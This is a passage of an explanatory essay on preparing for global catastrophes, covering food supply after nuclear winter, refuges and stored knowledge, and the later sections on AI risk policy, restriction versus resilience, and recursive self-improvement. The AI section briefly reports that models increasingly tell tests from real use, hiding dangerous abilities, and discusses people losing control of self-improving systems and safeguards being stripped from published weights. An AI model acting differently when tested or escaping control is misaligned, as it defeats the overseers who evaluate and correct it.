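One catastrophe can also make another more likely. In 1977 a bomb at an airport in the Canary Islands diverted flights to a smaller airport on Tenerife. Parked planes blocked the taxiway, so departing aircraft had to taxi along the runway, where two jumbo jets collided, killing 583 people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two global catastrophes in quick succession might similarly cause an extinction that neither would have caused alone. They acknowledge that their model leaves out interactions between layers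 of defence, such as travel restrictions that slow an epidemic but also delay research on a treatment.

### Food without sunlight

Soot from cities burning in a nuclear war, gas from a huge volcanic eruption or dust from an asteroid impact could each block sunlight for years and stop crops from growing. A government that can feed people without normal harvests is therefore better prepared for all three, even if it can't predict which will happen.

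Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, modelled the worst of these cases for which detailed climate simulations exist. In their scenario, a war between Russia and the United States puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and by the end of the second year the world's cropland is 16°C colder on average. If countries stop trading food and change nothing else, the food available in the model meets only 15% of the world's minimum calorie needs. The table shows how much more food would be available as people took further measures.

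| Measures taken | Needs met without food trade | Needs met with food trade |
|---|---|---|
| People waste less and eat crops meant for animals and biofuel | 29% | 52% |
| Governments also ration stocks and put people before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Producers also scale up new foods | 68% | 109% |

The new foods include seaweed, cold-tolerant crops, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The plan also calls for 190 million hectares of simple greenhouses, an area nearly the size of Mexico.

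Rivers and colleagues say their percentages are best read as an upper limit on how many people would survive. The model leaves out deaths from the explosions, frozen water pipes, continued fighting and the collapse of banks. Most of the team worked for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which promotes this kind of preparation. Still, the preparations would be cheap, at an estimated $30 million to $300 million for technical work and planning. Even if the new foods did half as well as the model suggests, they would feed hundreds of millions of people.

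Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, considered a more extreme case, in which every crop in the world dies at once and none can grow again. If this happened in September, just before the main harvest, American food stores could last 21 to 22 months, provided people wasted little and stopped feeding crops to animals. If it happened in December, they could last almost 70 months. Before the stores ran out, the United States would have to build factories to grow bacteria for food on natural gas. These would cost about $530 billion and use 16% of the country's yearly gas production and 6% of its electricity. Growing the same calories indoors under lamps would take almost seven times the electricity the country produces.

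Richards concludes that the factories could probably be ready in time, though a September disaster would leave little room for error. Today's bacterial protein lacks some nutrients, so producers would have to scale up other foods or supplements too. Most other large countries store much less food per person.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), written for the US Congress, finds that the greatest uncertainties are how cities would burn, how much smoke they would produce and how societies would react. These uncertainties compound. If the amount of smoke and the share that reaches the upper atmosphere could each be twice or half the best estimate, the total reaching the upper atmosphere could be anywhere from a quarter of the best estimate to four times as much. Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) reports that scientists remain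 divided on the climate effects. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, notes that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to everyone on Earth.

These doubts are less damaging because the new foods would also be useful after a volcanic eruption. Rivers and colleagues cite a yearly chance of about 0.01% for an eruption of the largest kind, or roughly 1% per century. That risk alone could justify spending a few hundred million dollars on planning, but hardly maintaining greenhouses over an area the size of Mexico. The food research also needs better evidence. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* recommends growing crops in small field trials that imitate the conditions, which would be a far better test than another model.

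### Food without industry

Some of these foods would be useless in a different kind of global disaster. A solar storm, a cyberattack or a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could disable electricity grids across large parts of the world. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues point out in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* that today's harvests depend on machinery, fertilisers and pesticides, which factories could not supply without power. ALLFED's *Catastrophic risks to food* puts the possible loss of staple crops at up to 48% if industry collapsed completely, compared with up to about 90% after a nuclear war.

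The sun would still shine, so farmers who use few manufactured inputs could carry on much as before, but a factory that feeds natural gas to bacteria would stop. Richards's plan depends on modern industry surviving intact, so it is a precaution against only one group of disasters, however varied their causes. Stored grain, the simplest of these measures and probably the most general, would help in either case, but only until it ran out.

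### Refuges

If a catastrophe can't reach everyone, some people will survive to start again. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish several ways it might reach everyone: a poison could spread through the whole atmosphere, a disease could travel with the people it infects, or someone could hunt down the survivors. An isolated shelter is most useful against the disease. It would also protect people from the poison if it could make its own air, but it would be a poor defence against a determined enemy who knew where it was.

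The philosopher Karim Jebari has proposed underground refuges that would be continuously occupied and self-sufficient. Nick Beckstead, a researcher on global risks, doubts that they would add much, because submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection. Each could be right about different disasters. A submarine crew might escape an epidemic, but it has food for only a few months and is poorly suited to starting a new society.

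Whole countries could also serve as refuges. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on which places would cope best with lost sunlight, lost infrastructure and pandemics, and found no country that would cope well with everything. Islands did better in the COVID-19 pandemic, with 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people compared with 194 elsewhere, because they could close their borders. But after a loss of infrastructure, the same isolation would leave them far from help and short of fuel and medicines.

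Australia appears most often in the review as a resilient country. It grows far more food than it needs, has varied climates and is far from most of the likely nuclear targets, although its alliance with the United States could make it a target. But the review largely counts how often researchers mention a country, and a small group of them has focused on Australia and New Zealand. Uruguay may be just as resilient but have received less attention.

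Humanity can avoid extinction as long as each possible catastrophe leaves at least one place from which people can recover, and that place can be different for each catastrophe. A second refuge with a different climate and food supply is therefore probably worth more than strengthening the first.

### Stored knowledge

Survivors would also need to know how to rebuild. *Civilisation Resilience* asks whether they could industrialise again now that people have used up the coal, oil and minerals that were easiest to reach. But they would inherit huge amounts of refined metal in ruined cities, and there is no good estimate of how far this would make up for the depleted resources.

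Seed stores have already proved useful. During the Syrian civil war, scientists lost access to an important collection of crop seeds near Aleppo. They had sent duplicates to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in the Norwegian Arctic, and from 2015 they used these to grow a new collection in Lebanon and Morocco. However, this disaster was local, so the scientists still had working aircraft, fields in other countries and colleagues who knew how to grow the plants.

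Know-how is harder to store than seeds. In the 2000s, American engineers needed more Fogbank, the code name for a nuclear warhead material that their predecessors had made in the 1980s. Few records existed, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Even with a large budget and access to modern industry, the engineers took years to work it out again. A library of manuals would help survivors of a catastrophe, but not as much as people who had practised the skills it described.

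### Deutsch's case for faster growth

The physicist David Deutsch argues for a different kind of preparation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people will always face problems they did not foresee, because nobody can predict what people will discover or what new difficulties a solution will bring. A society that concentrates on avoiding known dangers will sooner or later meet one it did not foresee, and will then need wealth and the ability to create new knowledge quickly. Deutsch goes further than Wildavsky, telling the journalist John Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge, and that only the laws of physics limit how much people can create.

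Caution doesn't avoid the problem, because halting progress is also dangerous. A society that had banned risky inventions in 1700 would have no vaccines and no way to deflect an asteroid. Deutsch also worries about societies that suppress criticism, since they lose the means to find their own mistakes. The Times Higher Education review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* describes his contrast between open Athens and closed Sparta.

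An essay in New York Moves gives Deutsch's example of a prisoner who hopes to escape. The prisoner can't know today what idea might come tomorrow, so shouldn't plan as if none ever will. There may be many ways out, and only one has to work. If there are 20, and each independently has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Deutsch adds that saving civilisation may be hard without being unlikely, just as a hard mathematical problem isn't necessarily one that nobody will solve. Unlike mathematicians, though, people facing a catastrophe have a deadline. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and they lost only time when an attempt failed. A country with 21 months of food can't wait that long, so knowledge of how to make food from gas would help it only if people had most of that knowledge before the crops died.

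Deutsch told Horgan that the response to climate change should be geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) first, protecting people from the effects of climate change second, and cutting emissions third. But if governments cooled the planet for decades by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere while emissions continued, they would create a risk that emission cuts do not. If a war then stopped the flights, most of the warming the particles had masked could return within a decade or two, when people would be least able to deal with it.

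The argument is also about civilisation as a whole. In a comment on *Book Review*, a discussion of Deutsch's book on the website LessWrong, a reader notes that the reasons for optimism would seem to hold even if half the world died. Knowledge might well keep growing after such a disaster, but this would not help the people it killed.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The more direct objection is that growth produces dangers as well as solutions. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

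Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear bombs can easily be made from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A government could not keep such a simple method secret for long, and a few people in any large population would use it. Even if society collapsed, survivors would pass the knowledge on, and it would become dangerous again once they relearned how to make glass and electricity.

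Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve problems that need every country's cooperation, and people have a wide variety of motives, with a few willing to destroy everything. Devastation means something at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's people or halving the world economy for more than ten years. This is well short of extinction, though Bostrom also describes a version of the hypothesis about irrecoverable catastrophes. He leaves open whether either version is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the main hypothesis is false.

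If every major invention has a 0.1% chance of being a black ball, the chance of avoiding one through a thousand inventions is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Faster growth only brings the black ball sooner. But some inventions make others less dangerous, as a commenter points out in the online discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Advances in medicine, for example, have reduced the risk from a deliberately released disease. If each invention makes the next one 1% less likely to be a black ball, the chance of ever drawing one is only about 10%, even if people keep inventing forever. The disagreement between Deutsch and Bostrom depends largely on whether protective inventions arrive early enough, and speeding up all research equally doesn't change the order in which inventions arrive.

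Bostrom's remedy would be much stronger policing and global government. He argues that a general ability to deal with easy mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. Critics often overlook that this claim is conditional. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of Bostrom, stresses that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if an invention that makes mass destruction easy exists.

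Such a system would be a general capacity, like a stockpile, but it would be for preventing disasters instead of recovering from them. Deutsch's argument helps to explain its danger. A government able to watch everyone could silence the people who notice its mistakes, and there would be no other country to learn from. More limited steps carry less of this risk. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own the machines.

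### What if no outside help comes?

Most of the evidence for resilience comes from places that had undamaged neighbours, as Bangladesh did when it imported rice after the 1998 floods. A global catastrophe could leave nobody able to help, so a good record in local disasters may be weak evidence of resilience to a global one.

In earlier centuries, even a very large shock left some regions with food to spare. After the 1815 eruption of Tambora, a volcano in what is now Indonesia, cold summers ruined harvests in western Europe. Jehn and colleagues credit imports from Russia with averting famine, though people in parts of Switzerland and southern Germany did starve. Today more countries depend on food from abroad, and five countries grow most of the world's wheat, maize, rice and soya beans.

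Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled how a war between India and Pakistan might affect this trade. The war would produce 37 million tonnes of soot and is much smaller than the one in Rivers's model, but most countries would still lose between half and all of their imports of the main crops. If a loss of infrastructure did similar damage to harvests, most countries would lose 25 to 50% of these imports, because the damage would be less concentrated in the main exporting countries.

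Suppose a country normally imports 40% of its food. If its own harvest falls by half and other countries' harvests are normal, it still has 70% of its usual supply and can try to buy more. If its imports also fall by three-quarters, it has 40% and nobody to buy more from.

The model may well be too optimistic, because it assumes that a country which loses 30% of its harvest also exports 30% less. Governments may cut exports much further, as Russia did in 2010. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear war could set off failures in food, water, energy and finance systems far from the explosions, because people have linked these systems for efficiency.

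Cutting the links in advance would be a mistake, however. In Rivers's model, the world can feed everyone if trade continues, but only 68% of people if it stops. Even Australia would run short of fuel, medicines and spare parts without trade. Countries should probably trade widely in normal times while keeping enough food and basic industry at home to manage for a while without imports. As with the breakable links between power grids, being able to cut trade links is useful mainly if they can be restored afterwards.

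Outside help also depends on what other governments decide. After a northern nuclear war, farmers in Argentina or Australia might still have food to sell, but their governments might keep it in case the next harvest failed. Rivers and colleagues argue that countries will be more willing to export if they know how to produce more food themselves. If so, a government that helps other countries prepare also protects its own imports.

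## How does the distinction apply to hazards that technology creates?

Dutch engineers could calculate how high a dike needed to be because they had decades of tide records, and because the sea behaves the same way whether or not anyone builds a dike. Planners dealing with a new technology often have neither advantage. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the main current case. AI policy researchers have borrowed many of their concepts from climate and disaster planning, although they use some of the terms differently.

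### How these hazards differ from climate

A river gauge may provide a century of measurements, but there is no long record of losses from advanced AI. As a partial substitute, Daniel Carpenter (2026) proposes in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would probably work better for estimating the size of a loss than its probability. An analyst can estimate what a week without electricity would cost a city, but can only guess at the chance that AI will help someone cause such a blackout.

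The hazard also changes while people study it, so an assessment of what AI can do may be out of date within a year, whereas a flood map may stay useful for ten. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that the computing needed to train the language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later, and far more people could afford to build one. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December, the best agents often finished tasks that take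 a skilled person a day or more.

Finally, some people who cause harm adapt to the defences. Suppose a water company has ten computer systems connected to the internet and secures nine of them. This removes 90% of the danger from random faults, but hardly any of the danger from an attacker who can easily try all ten. AI models can also behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers may fail to detect a dangerous ability.

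### Collingridge's dilemma

The British academic David Collingridge described the problem that new technology creates for governments in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change or restrict it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol is an example. In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol made engines run more smoothly. Some public health experts warned against it within a few years, but they couldn't prove that small amounts in the air were harmful. Car makers then designed engines that needed the fuel, and refiners invested in producing it. By the 1970s the evidence that lead harmed children was much better, but replacing the fuel took decades. Algeria, the last country to sell it for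 cars, stopped in 2021.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the dilemma. He looked for ways to keep a technology controllable after it had spread, and preferred decisions whose mistakes people could find quickly and correct cheaply. Hallegatte's reversible measures and the Thames pathway plan are based on similar reasoning.

With AI, control can disappear much faster than it did with petrol. A company can withdraw a model that customers use through its website. But if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, anyone can keep a copy and remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can reverse such a release.

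They also describe an "evidence dilemma". AI is improving faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks. Governments that wait may leave people unprotected, but acting early may entrench rules that don't work and can become as hard to change as the technology itself.

### Two meanings of adaptation

Bernardi and colleagues base their terms on climate policy, which distinguishes adaptation from mitigation (cutting emissions). Their equivalent of mitigation is "capability modification", which changes what AI systems can do or who can use them. Adaptation is anything else society does to reduce the harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent.

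This definition of adaptation covers problems whether or not anyone foresaw them. It includes compensation for cyberattack victims and backup power for hospitals, both of which many climate writers would call resilience. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean society's capacity to keep adapting. A resilient society can repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and check whether they worked.

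Bengio and colleagues instead treat adaptation as part of resilience. They define a resilient society as one that can resist AI-related shocks, absorb those it can't prevent, recover and then adapt. Resisting includes stopping an attack before it happens, which Wildavsky would have called anticipation. So here too, calling a measure "adaptation" or "resilience" doesn't show whether it depends on a forecast.

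### Avoid, defend and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation according to when it interrupts the chain of events that leads to harm. Their example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message to a particular person to get secret information. AI can write such messages in large numbers. In this case, the criminal targets an arms manufacturer and hopes to sell its weapon designs to a foreign government.

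Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can keep its employees' names and contact details off the internet, and the government can make punishment more likely.

Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The manufacturer can train staff to recognise suspicious messages, install software that warns them, and require a second employee's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.

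Remedies limit the damage once the criminal has the files. The manufacturer could have put false designs among the real ones. The government could also give engineers reasons not to work for the foreign buyer, because designs are much less useful without people who know how to apply them.

AI may change which of these measures is most valuable. Suppose a criminal sends 200 messages, each with an independent 1% chance of giving access to one employee's account. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. Training that halves each message's chance of success reduces this to 63%. But if AI lets the criminal send 2,000 messages, at least one will almost certainly succeed even after the training. The manufacturer then gains more by limiting what someone can reach from a single account, for example by requiring a second approval.

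Bernardi and colleagues begin with a "threat model", an account of how a particular AI system could lead to harm. Most of the resulting measures address a foreseen threat, so they are adaptation in the sense used here. Some are more general. To prepare for cyberattacks on essential services, Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid, which would also help after a storm.

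Society may not adapt in time to hazards that technology creates. Society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI may create new problems faster than institutions can deal with them. Some harms could also become permanent if they go unchecked even briefly.

### What evidence supports these measures?

The *International AI Safety Report* gives examples of all four parts of resilience. This table shows some of them.

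| Threat | Resist | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Trace contacts and quarantine people | Use stocks of vaccines and antibiotics | Strengthen international biosecurity rules |
| Cyberattack | Require more than a password to log in | Isolate infected systems and switch to backups | Restore data from offline copies | Collect incident reports and reward better security |
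| Fake video or audio | Teach people what AI can produce | Detect and label fakes | Tell people what was fake | Make those who spread fakes legally liable |

Most of these measures come from experience with threats that did not involve AI. This is partly an advantage, since quarantine works the same way whether or not AI helped design the disease. But Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most of them work against AI-related harm. Responses to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while software for detecting AI-generated content has had limited success.

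Evidence from other disasters is useful mainly for showing how one failure affects another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened relatively quickly, but road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work, so flights remained disrupted. A cyberattack could cause similar delays, but the evidence from Sandy doesn't show which defence against cyberattacks works best.

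AI can also help defenders. In 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for flaws in software, reportedly helped to stop attackers from exploiting one. But attackers can use similar tools, so the benefit depends on how quickly software owners fix the flaws. A large technology company may fix one within days, while a small hospital may not have anyone who can.

Money for this work is also limited. The British government's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but only part of that is meant for resilience.

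### Scoring a country's readiness

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how well a country could cope with dangerous uses of AI. Its indicators fall into three groups. Vulnerability covers existing conditions that make people easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on online services. Coping capacity covers what is available for an immediate response, such as medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies, such as screening DNA orders. The first version covers only cyber, chemical and biological attacks.

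Assessors could score each indicator from official statistics, questionnaires completed by local officials or outside experts, or both. They could then calculate a total or assign a label such as "high readiness". Gandhi and colleagues haven't settled on a method.

Gandhi and colleagues tested the framework on Australia, using public data. The country had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It scored very well on disease surveillance but did not require companies to screen DNA orders. The researchers did not calculate a total score. They also had no agreed standard of adequate resilience and no comparable scores for other countries, so they couldn't say whether Australia was well enough prepared.

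A total score would depend heavily on how researchers weight each group of indicators. Suppose one country scores 80 for coping capacity and 40 for adaptive capacity, while another scores 50 and 65. With equal weights, the first country leads by 60 to 57.5. If adaptive capacity counts twice as much, the second leads by 60 to 53. To choose the weights, researchers would need to know which indicators best predict how a country copes, but there have been too few AI-related disasters to find out.

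Many of the Australian figures come from the Global Health Security Index. Bollyky's study found that this index and other measures did not predict how well countries would do against COVID-19. The index ranked the United States first in 2019, shortly before the country had one of the highest death rates among rich countries. Such indicators are probably more useful as a checklist of measures to adopt, such as screening DNA orders in Australia, than as a forecast.

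### Should governments restrict AI or prepare for it?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations take time to adopt it. They oppose most "nonproliferation" measures, such as licences or bans on publishing model weights, which limit how many people can obtain powerful AI.

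One objection to restricting AI is that restrictions become harder to enforce as costs fall, since the techniques are already widely known. Another is that if only a few companies may supply AI, many services will depend on the same models and share the same flaws. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s for a similar reason, because so many people used Microsoft Windows. A society that relies on restrictions may also neglect its other defences, much as people behind a levee neglect to prepare for a flood.

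*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) applies the distinction to biological weapons. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can therefore screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials without restricting AI, and these measures also protect people from attackers who don't use AI. On cybersecurity, the paper points out that automated tools have long been better than people at finding many kinds of software flaws. Anyone could use these tools, but defenders gained the most because they had better access to their own systems.

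They admit that the early internet was less reassuring, since teenagers could bring down major websites. They also accept that restricting the most advanced AI may help briefly, while schools, hospitals and power grids improve their defences. Governments have been slow to pay for these improvements, which need laws, budgets and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a restriction may need only a presidential order.

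Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who argues that AI develops abilities its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Wildavsky had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from unpredictability, that people should rely more on their ability to recover. But restrictions don't always require a forecast. Licensing powerful models limits access to whatever they turn out to be able to do, while DNA screening guards against one known danger. Restriction and resilience can therefore each address both foreseen and unforeseen problems.

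### Harms that come too fast

Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that society can no longer consistently absorb the shocks that new technologies cause. In their view, destructive uses are easier to find than constructive ones, and laws, customs and international agreements take time to catch up.

Restrictions can provide some of that time, but estimates of how much vary. Kapoor and Narayanan think models with published weights are at most a few months behind the leading ones, while Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year.

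Suppose a new model can break into old hospital software, and criminals get a similar model six months later. If the hospitals need 18 months to replace the software and start when the first model appears, they are exposed for 12 months. If they had started a year earlier, they would have finished just in time. With the same early start but no delay before criminals got the model, they would have been exposed for six months. The hospitals need both the early start and the delay to avoid exposure, and the delay helps only if they use it to replace the software.

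### Harms that are too large to absorb

The blogger danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, is more worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until one becomes too powerful to contain. If people permanently lost control, they could not recover and learn from the mistake. danielms therefore wants governments to stop the development of the most advanced AI, but not to ban models with published weights, because those now available are not close to improving themselves. danielms works for a company that serves such models and so has an interest in keeping them legal.

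Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of catastrophe "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research may settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further observations resolved the doubt. But astronomers could keep watching for years before any impact, whereas with AI the decisive evidence might come only after people had lost control, which weakens the comparison.

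Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that some measures they favour could make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, harder to control. These include publishing the weights of more models and having several regulators instead of one. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. But published weights can't be recalled, so a government that changes course can stop only future releases.

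### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

By late 2026 much of the argument was about how fast companies should build new models, not only who should be able to use them. In September, Dario Amodei (2026) called for slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He runs Anthropic, which makes some of the most advanced models, and writes that the company had tried to put caution before speed while still succeeding commercially. In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risks depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. For example, whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how carefully its developers train it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

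In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote that resilience "must become central". They agreed that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but objected to making slower AI progress the main way to keep society safe. Both sides now accept some delay and some preparation, and disagree mainly about how much to rely on each.

People can also support resilience without expecting gradual change. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the website LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but suggests that their policies may still be right. It argues that if AI is unusually powerful, a country can't safely slow work on its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

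The largest remaining disagreement is about recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the "normal technology" view holds "unless and until" there is a sudden break of this kind. Kapoor and colleagues are testing whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research. In the first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. But those tests didn't cover the stronger models that companies have kept for internal use, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve. If later agents succeed, Narayanan's exception may apply, and the case for slowing development will be much stronger.
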